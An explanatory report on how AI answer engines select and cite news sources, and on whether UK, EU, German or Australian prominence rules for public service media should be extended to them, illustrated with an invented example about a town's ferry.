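# Should AI answer engines give regulated prominence to particular news sources?

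## How AI answer engines choose news sources

An AI answer engine searches the web and answers a question in its own words, usually with links to a few of the pages it used. The term covers chatbots with a search function, such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and the AI summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results. People now ask these systems about the news, and each answer cites only a few outlets. Broadcasters, publishers and governments disagree about who should choose those outlets.

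In an invented example, a resident of the harbour town of Kelmouth asks an engine, "Why is the Kelmouth ferry still not running?" The town's weekly paper, the *Courier*, broke the story after obtaining an inspection report that found corrosion in the hull. The national public broadcaster has four sentences about it on its regional page. A news agency's short report appears on the sites of a dozen national papers. The ferry company blames a shortage of spare parts, and passengers are trading theories in a long forum thread.

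### From the question to the answer

Each of these sources can gain or lose at six stages, depending on whether a crawler has copied its page, whether the engine retrieves that page, whether the page passes a second round of scoring, whether the answer includes facts from it, whether the answer names the outlet, and whether the answer links to the outlet.

Sources are first filtered before the resident types anything. A crawler is a program that visits web pages and copies them into an index, and an engine can rarely cite a page that no crawler has reached. According to Google's guide for website owners, a page can appear in Google's AI features only if it is in the Search index and eligible to appear in ordinary results with a snippet, the short extract under a link. The site must also be included in Search's generative AI features in Search Console, Google's dashboard for site owners. If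 the *Courier*'s web developer has blocked the crawler by mistake, the engine is unlikely to cite the paper, even though it broke the story.

The model either answers from its training data or searches the web. Recent news usually requires a search because the training data stops at some earlier date. *Web search in Latin America* (Kerche, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared search engines with language models on 1,901 current events, all later than the training data of every model tested, so that the models would very probably have to look them up. Google may show no AI answer at all. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), Google switches off its AI summaries, called AI Overviews, for some news queries, mainly those on breaking stories, and shows a row of original reports instead. A search for "Kelmouth ferry latest" might bring up that row.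 Someone who asks a "why" question wants background and is more likely to get a summary.

The model then rewrites the question. In what Google calls query fan-out, the model generates several related queries and runs them at the same time. In Google's own example, a question about a lawn full of weeds turns into searches for the best herbicides, for removing weeds without chemicals and for preventing them. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* describes a similar process, in which ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries and sends them to outside search providers. For the ferry, the queries might be "Kelmouth ferry suspension reason" and "Kelmouth ferry operator statement". The second is close to a request for the company's version. Neither contains "corrosion", the one search term for which the *Courier* would outrank every other source.

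The engine then retrieves pages that may help to answer the question, and a model writes from them. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, or grounding. Google uses its core Search ranking systems to retrieve pages. Language models from other companies often have no index of their own and, as Kerche and colleagues explain, get their results from search engines through software interfaces. An outlet that ranks badly in ordinary search therefore tends to be at a disadvantage in AI answers too. Consistent with this, Google tells site owners that established search optimisation still works for AI features and that they can ignore special files and markup for AI systems.

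Suppose the searches bring back forty pages about the ferry. Software then scores them again and keeps perhaps six. This step is called reranking, and the company's own judgement about sources can directly affect it. Kerche and colleagues note that language models may reorder search results by internal criteria, including how they handle paywalled pages and whether they give trusted domains extra visibility. Google says it sets a higher bar for supporting sources on what it calls "Your Money or Your Life" queries, where the quality of information is critical. Some outlets therefore already get extra prominence in some answers, on terms that the companies set.

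Source preference can tilt the result further. This is a model's tendency to favour the same content when it carries one outlet's name rather than another's. For example, a model might use a paragraph from the news agency instead of an identical one in the *Courier*.

A page can pass reranking and still contribute little to the answer. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, put 11,000 real search queries to several systems and measured how much of each cited page reached the summary. Wikipedia and longer pages contributed more than their share, while social media posts and forum discussions contributed less, by as much as 22 percentage points. In Kelmouth this would help the *Courier*'s two-thousand-word investigation and hurt the broadcaster's four sentences. The forum thread could be listed as a source without having supplied any facts.

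The model also sets the tone of the answer. Huang and colleagues found that tentative words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" made up 2.5% of the text when an OpenAI model answered from memory, 1.5% when the same model searched the web, and 1.0% in Google's AI Overviews. The study compared AI answers with one another, so it does not show whether a summary sounds more certain than the articles it draws on. Still, readers who rely on such words to notice that accounts conflict will find few of them.

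Finally, the engine attaches its citations. The answer may name an outlet in the sentence ("according to the *Courier*"), link to it, do both, or use its reporting without doing either. Earlier research reviewed by Kerche and colleagues found that language models cited their sources indirectly, inconsistently or not at all. ChatGPT collects cited pages, along with other relevant links, behind a Sources button, and OpenAI warns that its citations can be incomplete, outdated or wrong. The display also changes often, so a source can lose a visible link from one month to the next even if its journalism and ranking stay the same. In May 2026, Google vice president Budaraju announced more changes to how links appear in the company's AI answers (*5 new ways to explore the web with generative AI in Search*, 2026).

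### Ten links and three sources

Huang and colleagues found that an ordinary page of Google results had nine or ten links for nearly every query they tried, while OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini with web search cited a median of three sources. Google's AI Overviews cited an average of seven, but appeared for only 58% of the queries. The queries were general questions, many of them about history, entertainment or science, and GPT-4o-mini is a small model that is now old, so current products may well cite more sources on a news story. The two companies' systems also drew on different parts of the web. The hundred domains that AI Overviews cited most overlapped by 68% with the top hundred in Google's ordinary results, compared with 25% for the OpenAI model. Two Kelmouth residents using different apps could therefore get different accounts of the same ferry.

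The main problem with citing fewer sources is that readers may not learn that an account is disputed. On a page of ten links, the *Courier* might come seventh, under a headline about corrosion in the hull. Even a resident who never clicked on it could see from the headline that somebody disputes the company's story. If the engine instead gives one answer citing the company, the broadcaster and the agency, and all three repeat the explanation about spare parts, the answer seems complete and the resident sees no sign of a second account.

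In *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom*, Yu, Chi and colleagues (2026) argue that omissions are harder to detect in generative AI than in search engines, because generative AI synthesises sources instead of ranking them. They interviewed 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Those who used AI tools for research mostly treated gaps in the results as technical faults to be fixed with a better prompt or model, and seldom as a narrowing of the voices that reached them. Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common this is, but readers with no training in sourcing are unlikely to do better.

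The ten links are not a neutral baseline, because a ranked list is also a selection and its ranking strongly shapes where people click. Studies reviewed by Kerche and colleagues have found that search engines also tend to send attention to the same high-traffic sites across many queries. Someone who opens only the first link reads one source. The list is also still available. Google tells users in *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* that they cannot turn the summaries off but can choose a Web filter that shows only links. ChatGPT users can tell it to search again with a particular source. Both options depend on the reader suspecting that something is missing.

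Links help only if people follow them. Across 27 countries, 4% of the Reuters Institute's respondents said they always or often click through from an AI chatbot to the original news source, against 19% for search engines and 17% for social media. These percentages exaggerate the gap because they include people who never use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents do, so roughly four in ten of those users say they click through regularly. Those who click are also more likely than search users to say they want to verify the news or learn about its source. These figures are self-reported, however, and tracking data show much less clicking from Google's summaries. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center study in which users clicked on a source inside an AI Overview in just 1% of visits. They also clicked on ordinary results about half as often when a summary appeared. Since most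 readers don't click, being named in the text may do more for an outlet's reputation than a link, though only a link can bring it visitors.

### How many people get news this way

In a Reuters Institute survey of 48 countries, the share of people who use AI chatbots for news each week rose from 7% in 2025 to 10% in 2026. The share is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest, and it grew fastest among people aged 25 to 34. Most of the increase came from parts of Asia, Africa and Latin America and from southern and eastern Europe. Only 1% of people call AI their main source of news.

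Among the most intensive news consumers, 18% use chatbots for news, compared with 7% of those who look at the news once a day. The first people to rely on AI answers are therefore the best placed to notice a missing outlet, which for now limits the damage from poor selection. Users' trust weakens this protection, since 44% of them trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 20% of the public. A third of users also ask chatbots to judge how reliable a news source is, so the same engine both selects and evaluates their sources.

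Google's summaries reach far more people. In *I/O 2026*, his May address to developers, Google's chief executive said that AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that AI Mode, a conversational version of Search, had more than a billion (Pichai, 2026). By July, Google had combined the two into a single search experience (Pichai, 2026, *Q2 2026 earnings call*). These totals cover searches on every subject, so they can't be compared with the survey's 10%. The survey figure counts standalone chatbots and leaves out people who read a Google summary while looking up the background to a news story. The audience for AI-written answers about the news is therefore larger than 10%, but these figures don't show how much larger.

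### Prominence and the question it raises

Television raised a similar problem earlier, and many countries required TV platforms to make certain channels easy to find. Prominence is how easily people can find a service or piece of content on a platform, and a prominence rule is a legal duty to make particular services or content easy to find. These rules usually benefit public service media, which are broadcasters with legal duties to serve the public, such as the BBC in Britain or ZDF in Germany, whether they are funded by the public or by advertising. A listed source is an outlet that qualifies for prominence under such a rule. In Kelmouth, the national broadcaster would almost certainly be one. Whether the *Courier* would be depends on who writes the list, and that could determine whether the resident ever hears about the corrosion.

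Broadcasters now want a similar duty for AI assistants, which would legally require answer engines to give listed sources prominence in replies about the news. Others want engines to rank every source by the same rules, a principle known as search neutrality when it applies to search engines. A third group objects to governments preferring any news source, however it is selected. A fourth would leave the ranking to the companies but ask them to disclose how they choose sources, pay publishers and let users pick the outlets they see.

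## Prominence rules for television, and the plans to extend them

A prominence rule has to specify who benefits, which platforms must comply, what counts as prominent and who enforces it. These questions were fairly easy to answer for television, because viewers used to choose from a numbered list of channels.

The electronic programme guide is the on-screen list of channels that comes with a set-top box or a television with an aerial. Section 310 of the UK's Communications Act 2003 requires Ofcom, the communications regulator, to write a code for the companies that run these guides. The code must make them give public service channels the degree of prominence Ofcom considers appropriate. Parliament named the channels in the Act, so Ofcom does not decide whether BBC One qualifies. Guide companies need a licence from Ofcom, and they breach it if they ignore the code.

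The Act doesn't specify channel numbers, and Ofcom's early code left guide companies to decide much of what was appropriate. In 2019 Ofcom rewrote the code to set minimum positions from 2021. As a result, public service broadcasters run the first five channels viewers find when they switch on, according to *Watch this Space* (2026), a consultation paper from the Department for Culture, Media and Sport.

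In return for these positions, broadcasters have to meet quotas for original, independent and regional programmes, and Ofcom holds their news to standards of accuracy and impartiality. The government calls this exchange the "compact". An outlet gets onto the list by accepting these duties, and no official has to compare its journalism with a rival's.

Streaming has weakened the arrangement. Smart TVs usually open on a home screen of apps, which the manufacturer can lay out as it likes, and the programme guide may be several clicks away. Broadcast television now reaches only 43% of 16- to 24-year-olds each week, by the government's figures, while streaming services and video sharing platforms account for 74% of that group's video time.

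### The Media Act 2024

Parliament responded by adding a new part to the 2003 Act, *Prominence on television selection services*, which extends the prominence rules from channel numbers to apps.

The new list consists of broadcasters' streaming apps. BBC iPlayer qualifies automatically. The other public service broadcasters must apply to Ofcom, which asks whether the app makes a significant contribution to the broadcaster's public service remit. The *Media Act 2024* (2024) also requires a broadcaster that wants a second app on the list to show that the app can satisfy the needs of a specific audience. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that only services that mainly offer visual programmes are eligible, which rules out the BBC's audio app, BBC Sounds. By the same test, the BBC's news website, which is mostly text, would not qualify. Newspapers cannot apply. In Kelmouth, the Act protects the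 broadcaster's television app but not the regional page with four sentences about the ferry, or the *Courier*.

The Secretary of State decides which platforms owe the duty, after a recommendation from Ofcom. The legal term for these platforms is "television selection service". informitv's *Principles of prominence* (2025) describes such a service as one that runs over the internet in connection with internet television equipment, presents streaming services to users and lets them choose between them. Ministers specify the equipment in regulations, and the regime is aimed at smart TVs, set-top boxes and streaming sticks. A chatbot on a phone does not meet the definition, because a phone is not television equipment and the chatbot is not designed to present a choice of streaming services. An assistant built into a television is a closer case. It is arguably part of the selection service when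 a viewer asks for something to watch and it offers a row of programmes, but it would probably fall outside the regime when it answers a news question, such as why a ferry service has stopped.

The next step is to add two duties, must-offer and must-carry. Must-offer requires a broadcaster with a listed app to make it available to every regulated platform. Otherwise, broadcasters could keep their apps off rival platforms to favour Freely, the streaming platform that four of them launched together. Must-carry requires the platform to include the app. Without that duty, a television manufacturer could refuse an app until the broadcaster handed over a share of its advertising revenue.

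The Act leaves the commercial terms to negotiation but sets objectives for them. For example, a deal should not undermine the broadcaster's ability to fulfil its remit or disproportionately restrict the platform's freedom to innovate. Ofcom issues guidance on these negotiations and can settle disputes. Prominence rules for answer engines would also need some version of must-offer, because an engine cannot feature a page that its crawler has no permission to copy.

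The prominence duty applies only after that. A regulated platform must give "an appropriate degree of prominence" to each listed app it carries. Ofcom's *The Media Act* (2026), a running account of the regulator's work on the law, adds that the duty covers the broadcasters' public service programmes as well as their apps, and that both must be easily accessible. "Appropriate" again has no numerical definition, and Ofcom has to explain in its code of practice what would satisfy the duty. Ofcom can investigate and fine a platform that falls short.

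Ofcom published the final code for platforms such as Freely and Sky Stream on 26 November 2026 (Jackson, 2026, *New Ofcom code pushes PSB content to UK internet connected TV platforms*). According to KBY Technologies' *Ofcom Final Code*, a news item from the next day, six apps should appear near the top of the home screen: BBC iPlayer, ITVX, Channel 4, Channel 5, S4C Clic and STV Player. The same item reports that the rules have no start date yet. When most of the new part took effect in August 2024, ministers held back several sections, including the one containing the prominence duty.

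The Act became law in May 2024, but the code took another two and a half years to finish, and the duty itself has yet to take effect. During those two and a half years, Ofcom consulted on how it would choose platforms, then on which ones to recommend, then on the code. The problem was fairly stable, involving six well-known apps and a home screen, whereas over the same period Google launched AI Mode and then merged it with AI Overviews.

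### What a smart speaker must do

The nearest precedent for AI assistants is in the radio part of the same Act. It regulates "radio selection services", which are online services that let listeners choose an internet radio station by voice. Amazon's Alexa is a familiar example. The Secretary of State again decides which services to regulate, taking advice from Ofcom and considering whether a significant number of people in the UK use them.

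Suppose a resident of Kelmouth asks a regulated speaker to play Harbour Radio. If Harbour Radio is the online version of a station licensed by Ofcom, the speaker has to play it. The company behind the speaker can't charge the station for this, and it can't put its own advertising before the broadcast without the station's agreement. Stations may also say which service they want to be played through, and the speaker should normally respect that. The BBC, for instance, might want its stations played through BBC Sounds rather than another company's radio app. These duties protect community stations run by volunteers as well as large stations such as Radio 4.

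This duty is much easier to write than one about news answers, mainly because the listener has already chosen the station. Nobody has to judge whether Harbour Radio is accurate, popular or better than its rivals. There is one right response, and anyone can test for it by asking for the station a hundred times and counting the failures. The speaker also plays the station's own broadcast in full, so nobody has to assess how much of it was kept. Some difficulties remain, such as stations with similar names or networks with regional versions, but these are questions of fact.

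Someone who asks an answer engine "Why is the Kelmouth ferry still not running?" has not named a source. Several outlets could supply part of the answer, and the engine will rewrite whatever it takes from them. A duty to favour listed sources would have to specify how many of them must appear, whether a mention is enough or the facts must come from them, and what the engine should do when the listed source has only four sentences on the subject and an unlisted one has the inspection report.

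Even on a speaker, the Act's station duty depends on the listener asking for a station, so it is unclear how the Act treats "Play the news", which specifies a type of programme but no provider. If a listener asks "What's the news in Kelmouth?", the assistant may read out a summary it has written itself instead of playing a broadcast. The speaker is then acting as an answer engine, and the radio rules don't apply.

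One part of the speaker model would carry over to answer engines fairly easily. If someone asks an engine, "What has the *Courier* reported about the ferry?", a rule could require it to look for the *Courier*'s own pages, link to them directly and charge the paper nothing. This would protect readers who already know the *Courier* exists, but it would not help the resident who asked the open question and has never heard of the inspection report.

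These duties are not fully in place either. In October 2025, Ofcom published draft recommendations on which voice platforms to regulate. As of February 2026, it planned to publish the final recommendations in the spring and then consult on a code of practice.

### The European Union, Germany and Australia

Other legislators have settled the same questions differently, and none of their rules was written with written answers in mind.

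| | Who benefits | Who owes the duty | What they must do | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Media Act 2024 | Public service broadcasters' streaming apps | Connected-TV platforms that ministers designate | Carry the apps and give them appropriate prominence | Ofcom |
| EU, Article 7a | Audiovisual services "of general interest" | Each country decides | Each country decides | National regulators |
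| Germany, section 84 | Public broadcasters and selected private services | User interfaces for television and similar services | Make them easy to find | State media authorities |
| Australia, Part 9E | Free-to-air broadcasters' services and apps | Suppliers of connected TV devices | Meet minimum requirements for the home screen | Australian Communications and Media Authority |

The UK requires prominence, while the EU leaves the decision to its member states. Article 7a of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, the EU's main law on television and video, allows them to take measures to ensure appropriate prominence for audiovisual media services of general interest. It doesn't define general interest or specify which platforms a country may regulate. According to a recital, countries should act only where necessary for a clearly defined public goal, such as media pluralism, and the obligations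 they impose must be proportionate.

The article covers only audiovisual services, such as television channels and streaming players, so it offers no obvious basis for requiring AI assistants to promote a newspaper's written investigation. A country that wants to regulate online companies based elsewhere in the EU, as many of the large ones are, faces a second obstacle. In a 2023 case brought by Google, Meta and TikTok against Austria's media regulator, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a member state cannot impose general obligations on a whole category of online services established in other member states. A national prominence rule for AI assistants could be challenged on the same ground.

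Germany has gone furthest in deciding which private outlets deserve prominence. Section 84 of its Interstate Media Treaty (the *Medienstaatsvertrag*, an agreement among the sixteen federal states) covers the menus through which people reach television and similar online services, including audio menus. These menus must make it easy to find public broadcasters' offerings and private ones that make a special contribution to the diversity of opinion and programming. The state media authorities select the private offerings for three years at a time.

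The treaty tells the authorities to base this choice on how much political news and how much regional and local information a service carries, how much it produces itself, how many trained journalists work on it, how accessible it is to disabled people, and what it offers in European productions and programmes for young people. Officials can count these things, but most of them describe the outlet as a whole, so a service could do well on every one and still have no information about the ferry. The treaty also requires that users can easily change the order in which a menu shows services, so the official order is only a default.

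The German states chose another approach for search engines and social networks, the platforms closest to answer engines. The same treaty requires these companies to disclose the main criteria they use to select and rank content, and it forbids them to systematically disadvantage journalistic offerings without a good reason. It doesn't require them to put public-value services first.

Australia's rule is the narrowest and perhaps the simplest to check. A 2024 amendment added Part 9E to the Broadcasting Services Act 1992, with the details in regulations. Since January 2026, suppliers of new connected televisions and similar devices have had to install the free-to-air broadcasters' apps and make them available on the main screen. They can't charge the broadcasters for this minimum position. An inspector can check compliance on a new set because its home screen looks much the same in every house,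 whereas an AI answer has no fixed layout to inspect.

### The Green Paper of June 2026

On 23 June 2026 the British government used a Green Paper to propose extending the prominence rules beyond televisions. Green Papers set out ideas for consultation before ministers commit themselves. The law firm CMS wrote in *Government consultation on a new direction for UK media* that the paper seemed in some ways premature, since the Media Act would not be fully in force for some time.

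DCMS put forward two prominence plans. The first covers news on social media. The government will "explore legislative options" for requiring social media platforms, and potentially video sharing platforms, to make trustworthy news prominent and easy to discover. This would benefit news from public service broadcasters, and possibly from national and local news publishers. The second plan covers all kinds of public service programmes on video platforms such as YouTube, including drama and children's television. For these, the government strongly prefers voluntary deals, like the one the BBC and YouTube announced in January 2026, and has not decided whether to legislate.

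Ministers justified the news plan partly by the riots that followed the Southport stabbings in the summer of 2024. Ofcom found that recommendation algorithms were pivotal in spreading misleading and divisive accounts, and research for the department credited local media with calming tensions by featuring community leaders, religious leaders and the police. The consultation therefore asked whether prominence should be permanent or apply only in periods of heightened vulnerability, and whether individual users should be able to switch it off.

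The government set itself six principles for the news regime:

- Audience led: the regime should balance prominence for news against users' control over what they see.
- Future-proofed: it should be flexible across different platforms and able to evolve with technology and advances in AI.
- Outcomes based: platforms should find it feasible and have freedom over how they achieve the result.
- Comprehensive and relevant: people in every part of the UK should get news that matters to them, with the right balance between national and local providers.
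- Plurality of views: only high-quality sources should benefit, but the rules should not be so prescriptive that they harm plurality or add to publishers' commercial problems.
- Open criteria: the government should settle what makes a provider "trustworthy" transparently, with checks and balances and with regard to media freedom.

The fourth and fifth principles are the hardest to satisfy together when space is short. A social media feed can show a national broadcaster's post and, a few posts later, a local paper's, but an answer with three citations has much less room for that balance. The third principle would suit answer engines better, since it would let a company decide whether to change its retrieval, reranking or link display. But someone would have to define the outcome in terms that outsiders can measure.

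The government has not chosen its criteria for what counts as "trustworthy", but it suggested starting from the definition of a recognised news publisher in the Online Safety Act 2023. This definition includes broadcasters. It also includes UK-based organisations whose main purpose is to publish news-related material written by different people, provided they exercise editorial control, follow a standards code and have a way of resolving complaints.

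The *Courier* would probably qualify if it has a standards code and a complaints procedure, as would the news agency. A single reporter publishing a newsletter would not, however good the reporting, and neither would the ferry company or the forum. The definition is based on how an organisation works, not on whether its articles are accurate. The resulting list would be far longer than the Media Act's six apps, and if hundreds of publishers qualify, the platform still has to choose among them. The government is also considering extra conditions for outlets that benefit, such as stricter standards for their own use of AI. Enders Analysis' *Prominence for news online* (2026) calls the exercise "a definitional minefield".

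A different part of the paper could matter more for AI in the long run. The government is reconsidering what counts as public service media, and it outlined three possible models. It could designate institutions, as it does now; designate particular services, which might include a documentary channel on YouTube; or decide whether individual pieces of content meet an agreed definition, whoever made them. The content model fits answer engines best because they retrieve pages. An investigation in the *Courier* could qualify, for example, while the same paper's horoscope did not. But people or software would have to classify an enormous number of pages, and do it within minutes for breaking news.

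### Whether the plans reach AI

The Green Paper does not name AI assistants among the services the new duty would cover. In the same chapter, the government warned that AI news summaries satisfy readers without sending them to the publisher, which weakens the publisher's brand and reduces its visitors and income. It concluded that generative AI made the case for intervention "more urgent than ever". But the measures it linked to AI were of other kinds, such as work on labelling AI-generated content and detecting deepfakes. For Google's AI summaries, it pointed to a requirement from the Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's competition regulator, about publishers' control over how Google uses their content.

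Search engines are also missing from the list. The department counted them, along with social media and news aggregators, among the intermediaries that six in ten adults use for news, but its prominence proposal covers only social media and possibly video sharing. Under the proposal as drafted, a platform might have to promote the *Courier*'s post about the ferry in a feed, but Google would not have to cite the article in an AI Overview.

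The principle of evolving with AI leaves room to include chatbots later. Parliament could write the duty so that ministers can add new kinds of service, much as the Media Act lets them designate platforms. Even without that power, the plan may cover some chatbots, such as Grok within X, because the government wants news to be prominent "within user interfaces". Whether that phrase would cover a chatbot's answers would depend on the wording of a law that nobody has drafted.

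As of December 2026, the British plan is still a proposal. The consultation ran until 31 August, according to *My response to the government's consultation on social media* (The Whip Line, 2026), a newsletter post that opposed giving established broadcasters priority over individual creators. DCMS's consultation page, *Watch this space*, says final policy positions will follow the responses. In late September, *Platforms Will Push Back* (Taylor, 2026) still asked whether the idea was workable. If ministers choose to legislate, it would probably be several more years before any platform had to comply, judging by the Media Act.

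The EU is at an earlier stage. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires the European Commission to evaluate the law by 19 December 2026 and propose changes if they are needed. On 23 November a Commission vice-president announced that the revision would be delayed until the first quarter of 2027, according to *Directive SMA* (2026), a report in the French trade journal Satellifacts. So there is no proposed text that could include AI, and the current directive does not mention AI assistants. The previous revision took more than four years, from the Commission's proposal in May 2016 to the September 2020 deadline for national laws. At that pace, a proposal made early in 2027 would not reach national law until 2031.

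## The case for a legal duty

No prominence rule in Britain or the EU yet covers answer engines. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), the association of Europe's public service broadcasters, wants that to change, and Ofcom has made much of the same case for other platforms. Their argument has five steps:

1. People need reliable news, both to take part in public life and to stay safe.
2. A few interfaces now largely determine which news people see.
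3. The companies behind those interfaces choose what to show for commercial reasons, which don't reliably favour accurate news.
4. A company that promotes reliable news voluntarily can stop at any time.
5. The law should therefore make reliable news easy to find on those interfaces.

### Whether public service news informs people

A law that promotes particular outlets assumes that those outlets leave their audiences better informed. The British evidence for this comes from Ofcom's *The relationship between the use of PSBs for news and societal outcomes* (2025), a discussion paper on public service broadcasters (PSBs). It uses a survey of 2,557 people from the summer of 2022. Respondents took two quizzes with a total of six true and six false statements on subjects such as the economy, healthcare and climate change.

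Ofcom estimated that people who had used a public service broadcaster for news in the past month had a 77.3% chance of recognising at least four of the true statements, compared with 72.3% for people who had not. The estimate adjusts for age, education, income and the use of other news sources. Ofcom found a similar gap between people with a bachelor's degree and people whose highest qualification was GCSEs, the exams pupils in England usually sit at 16. Users of public service news also trusted institutions more and were more likely to have voted in 2019.

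Ofcom says these results show correlation, not causation. It ran no randomised trial, and people who already follow public affairs may be more likely to watch the BBC. Ofcom also cites an American experiment by Broockman and Kalla, in which Fox News viewers who switched some of their viewing to CNN became better informed and less polarised while the experiment lasted. So changing sources can inform people, but both channels are commercial, and the experiment didn't test the effect of public service news.

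In further checks, Ofcom found that the link with knowledge was stronger for people who used the broadcasters online than for those who watched them on television, which helps the case for extending prominence beyond TV sets. But people who relied mainly on television for news did not score significantly better on the quizzes, while those who relied mainly on radio, newspapers and magazines did. That result supports prominence for the *Courier* more than for a list of television companies.

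The survey also predates ChatGPT, so it can't show whether people would learn as much from a broadcaster's reporting if they read it as two sentences in an AI summary. Ofcom's findings make the first step plausible, but a five-point gap of uncertain cause is weak support for a legal duty.

### The argument from emergencies

In an emergency, people need accurate information within minutes, and a false claim can get someone hurt. *One year on, has the Government learned the lessons* (2025), an article by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, describes how quickly false stories led to harm in the riots of summer 2024. Nobody can build a prominence system during a riot, so a duty would have to be in force beforehand.

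Suppose the Kelmouth ferry returns to service and loses power one night with eighty passengers aboard. A relative asks an engine whether it has sunk. The forum is full of rumours, and the national broadcaster has a one-line report, confirmed by the coastguard, that everyone is safe. A rule that made the engine use that report would clearly do good. Google might get the same result by withholding its summary and showing original reports, as it does for some breaking stories, but no law requires it to.

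British ministers rely heavily on the 2024 riots. In *Culture Secretary speech at Society of Editors conference 2026*, Nandy (2026) praised journalists at four local newspapers in north-west England, including the *Liverpool Echo* and the *Southport Reporter*, for reporting accurately while misinformation spread online. She said they had told the story of the community's response "almost uniquely in the media". On the same day, her department launched its plan for local media, *Amplify* (DCMS, 2026), which states as fact that local outlets helped to calm tensions.

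The research behind that statement is more cautious. For DCMS's *The role of local media in communities affected by the summer riots* (2026), the Behavioural Insights Team interviewed 24 people in Liverpool, Birmingham and the Hampshire borough of Rushmoor. Half were journalists or community leaders, and half were residents who had followed local media at the time. Participants *felt* that local outlets had helped calm things down, but some also accused them of scaremongering for publishing details of planned gatherings, and some in Liverpool thought the coverage exaggerated the violence. The interviews took place six months after the riots, and the researchers sent participants a selection of articles beforehand, which may have shaped their memories.

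The same team analysed the topics in about 30,000 online articles. Counter-protests and anti-racism demonstrations took up 6.2% of local coverage and 6.1% of national coverage. These similar shares cast some doubt on Nandy's "almost uniquely", although they are weak evidence about the tone of the coverage.

None of this tests whether making local reporting more prominent would have reduced the violence. It also supports a different list from the one in television law, because the papers Nandy praised are commercial newspapers, which the Media Act's prominence rules don't cover. Prominence would also do little where there is little reporting to promote. Rushmoor, where complaints about unbalanced coverage kept recurring, had two local outlets, compared with nine in Liverpool and eleven in Birmingham.

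The EBU gives the example of the 2025 power cuts in Spain and Portugal, when people turned to broadcasters for reliable information. But AI assistants are least likely to work during a blackout.

### Why supporters don't rely on goodwill

Ofcom's *Transmission Critical* (2025), a review of public service media, contains much of the evidence that a few interfaces now shape what people see. Seven in ten UK adults get news online, 51% use social media for it and 28% use search engines. In earlier research, Ofcom found that people looked at items at the top of a social media feed almost 15 times longer than at items further down. Ofcom also searched YouTube for popular news terms with the location set to the UK. Public service broadcasters supplied only 6% of the top ten results, and three-quarters of the videos came from other countries, partly because foreign stories led the news on some of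 the days Ofcom searched.

Answer engines don't yet have that kind of reach, since only 1% of people call AI their main source of news. But Noel Curran, the EBU's director general, argued in a June 2026 speech that the law will be out of date very soon if legislators don't cover the new interfaces now (Curran (2026), in *It's time to get prominence right*). The Media Act's slow progress gives his argument some support. His colleague Luis Jiménez said that AI companies make bylines and editorial principles invisible to audiences, so people lose the means of judging whom to trust (quoted in Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026)).

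Curran argues that technology companies answer to shareholders and that commercial deals determine what people see first. This describes a smart TV's home screen well, because streaming companies pay for positions on it. An answer engine's incentives are less clear. It may favour sources that are cheap to use or already licensed, but it may also lose customers if its answers are wrong. The evidence of harm is also weaker. In Ofcom's *Annex 3 survey analysis*, an earlier study of the same 2022 survey, people who relied most on search engines for news knew less than users of traditional media on one measure of news use, but the difference disappeared on other measures. Users of news aggregators showed no significant difference at all. Ofcom's clearest findings of this kind concern social media, which works less like an answer engine than search does.

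Ofcom uses Canada as its example of a platform dropping news. Meta blocked news on Facebook and Instagram there after a law required it to negotiate payments to publishers. According to research that Ofcom cites, Canadian outlets lost 85% of their engagement on the two platforms, and users probably saw more low-quality information. This shows how much publishers can lose when a platform drops news. But Meta was responding to a law, and without a must-carry rule, a company could escape a prominence duty in the same way. An answer engine could do so by declining to answer questions about the news.

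In that July 2025 review, Ofcom called it "critical" that broadcasters and YouTube work together to make public service content prominent on fair commercial terms, above all news and children's programmes, and it asked the government to consider whether legislation should underpin this. Prominence would go first to the public service broadcasters, because they already have to meet standards of accuracy and impartiality, and might extend to a limited number of other UK providers. Cristina Nicolotti Squires, Ofcom's director responsible for broadcasting, called prominence for news on video platforms the "next logical step" after the Media Act (Brooker, in *Public service broadcasters need 'stable' funding for news and prominence on Youtube*).

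Ofcom left the hardest design questions to ministers, including whether must-carry and must-offer duties would apply. It also warned that trials of changes to people's feeds had produced mixed results. It made no similar recommendation about AI news summaries, but passed on suggestions from others, such as giving publishers control over the use of their content and requiring AI companies to pay for licences.

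In March 2026 Nandy still preferred a voluntary arrangement for video platforms, but she threatened to legislate if progress didn't speed up. In its June Green Paper, the government was exploring legislation for news on social media. In July the Media Board (2026), which brings together the EU's national media regulators, also proposed stronger prominence for services of general interest.

### What the EBU asked for

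Curran spoke in Brussels on 9 June 2026, at an event about the revision of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive. He asked for a binding obligation with penalties, a scope that includes AI, and provisions that can change as the technology does. The EBU wants a binding rule partly because the current one is optional for member states, which it says has held back national laws (Advanced Television's *EBU* (2025)). What the obligation would require depends on the interface:

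- On smart TVs and car dashboards, broadcasters' apps should be among the most visible on the first screen, one click away, without having to pay for the position.
- In search and recommendations, platforms should actively surface the broadcasters' content and use it only with their consent.
- In AI assistants, the broadcasters want their content "cited, attributed and linked back".

In a separate campaign called Facts In: Facts Out, the EBU also calls on technology companies to get authorisation before using news in generative AI models and to attribute it properly.

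The demand about AI assistants covers how an engine treats a broadcaster's content after using it, but does not require the engine to choose that content. If the engine answers the ferry question from the national broadcaster's four sentences, the EBU's wording requires it to name the broadcaster and link to the page. If it relies on the ferry company's statement instead, it has no obligation to the broadcaster, and the resident still hears only about spare parts. A rule limited to credit could even discourage engines from using listed sources, because only those sources would bring obligations.

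Curran probably wants more than credit, since he also said that any serious prominence framework must cover AI interfaces. His demand that search platforms actively surface the content would require them to select it. Google has now combined AI answers with its search results, so a law that copied his list would have to specify whether the demand for credit or the demand for surfacing applies to an AI Overview.

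The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) has also backed a letter asking the European Commission to designate the main providers of virtual assistants as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms. Designation would restrict practices such as providers favouring their own services, but it would not oblige them to promote anyone's news.
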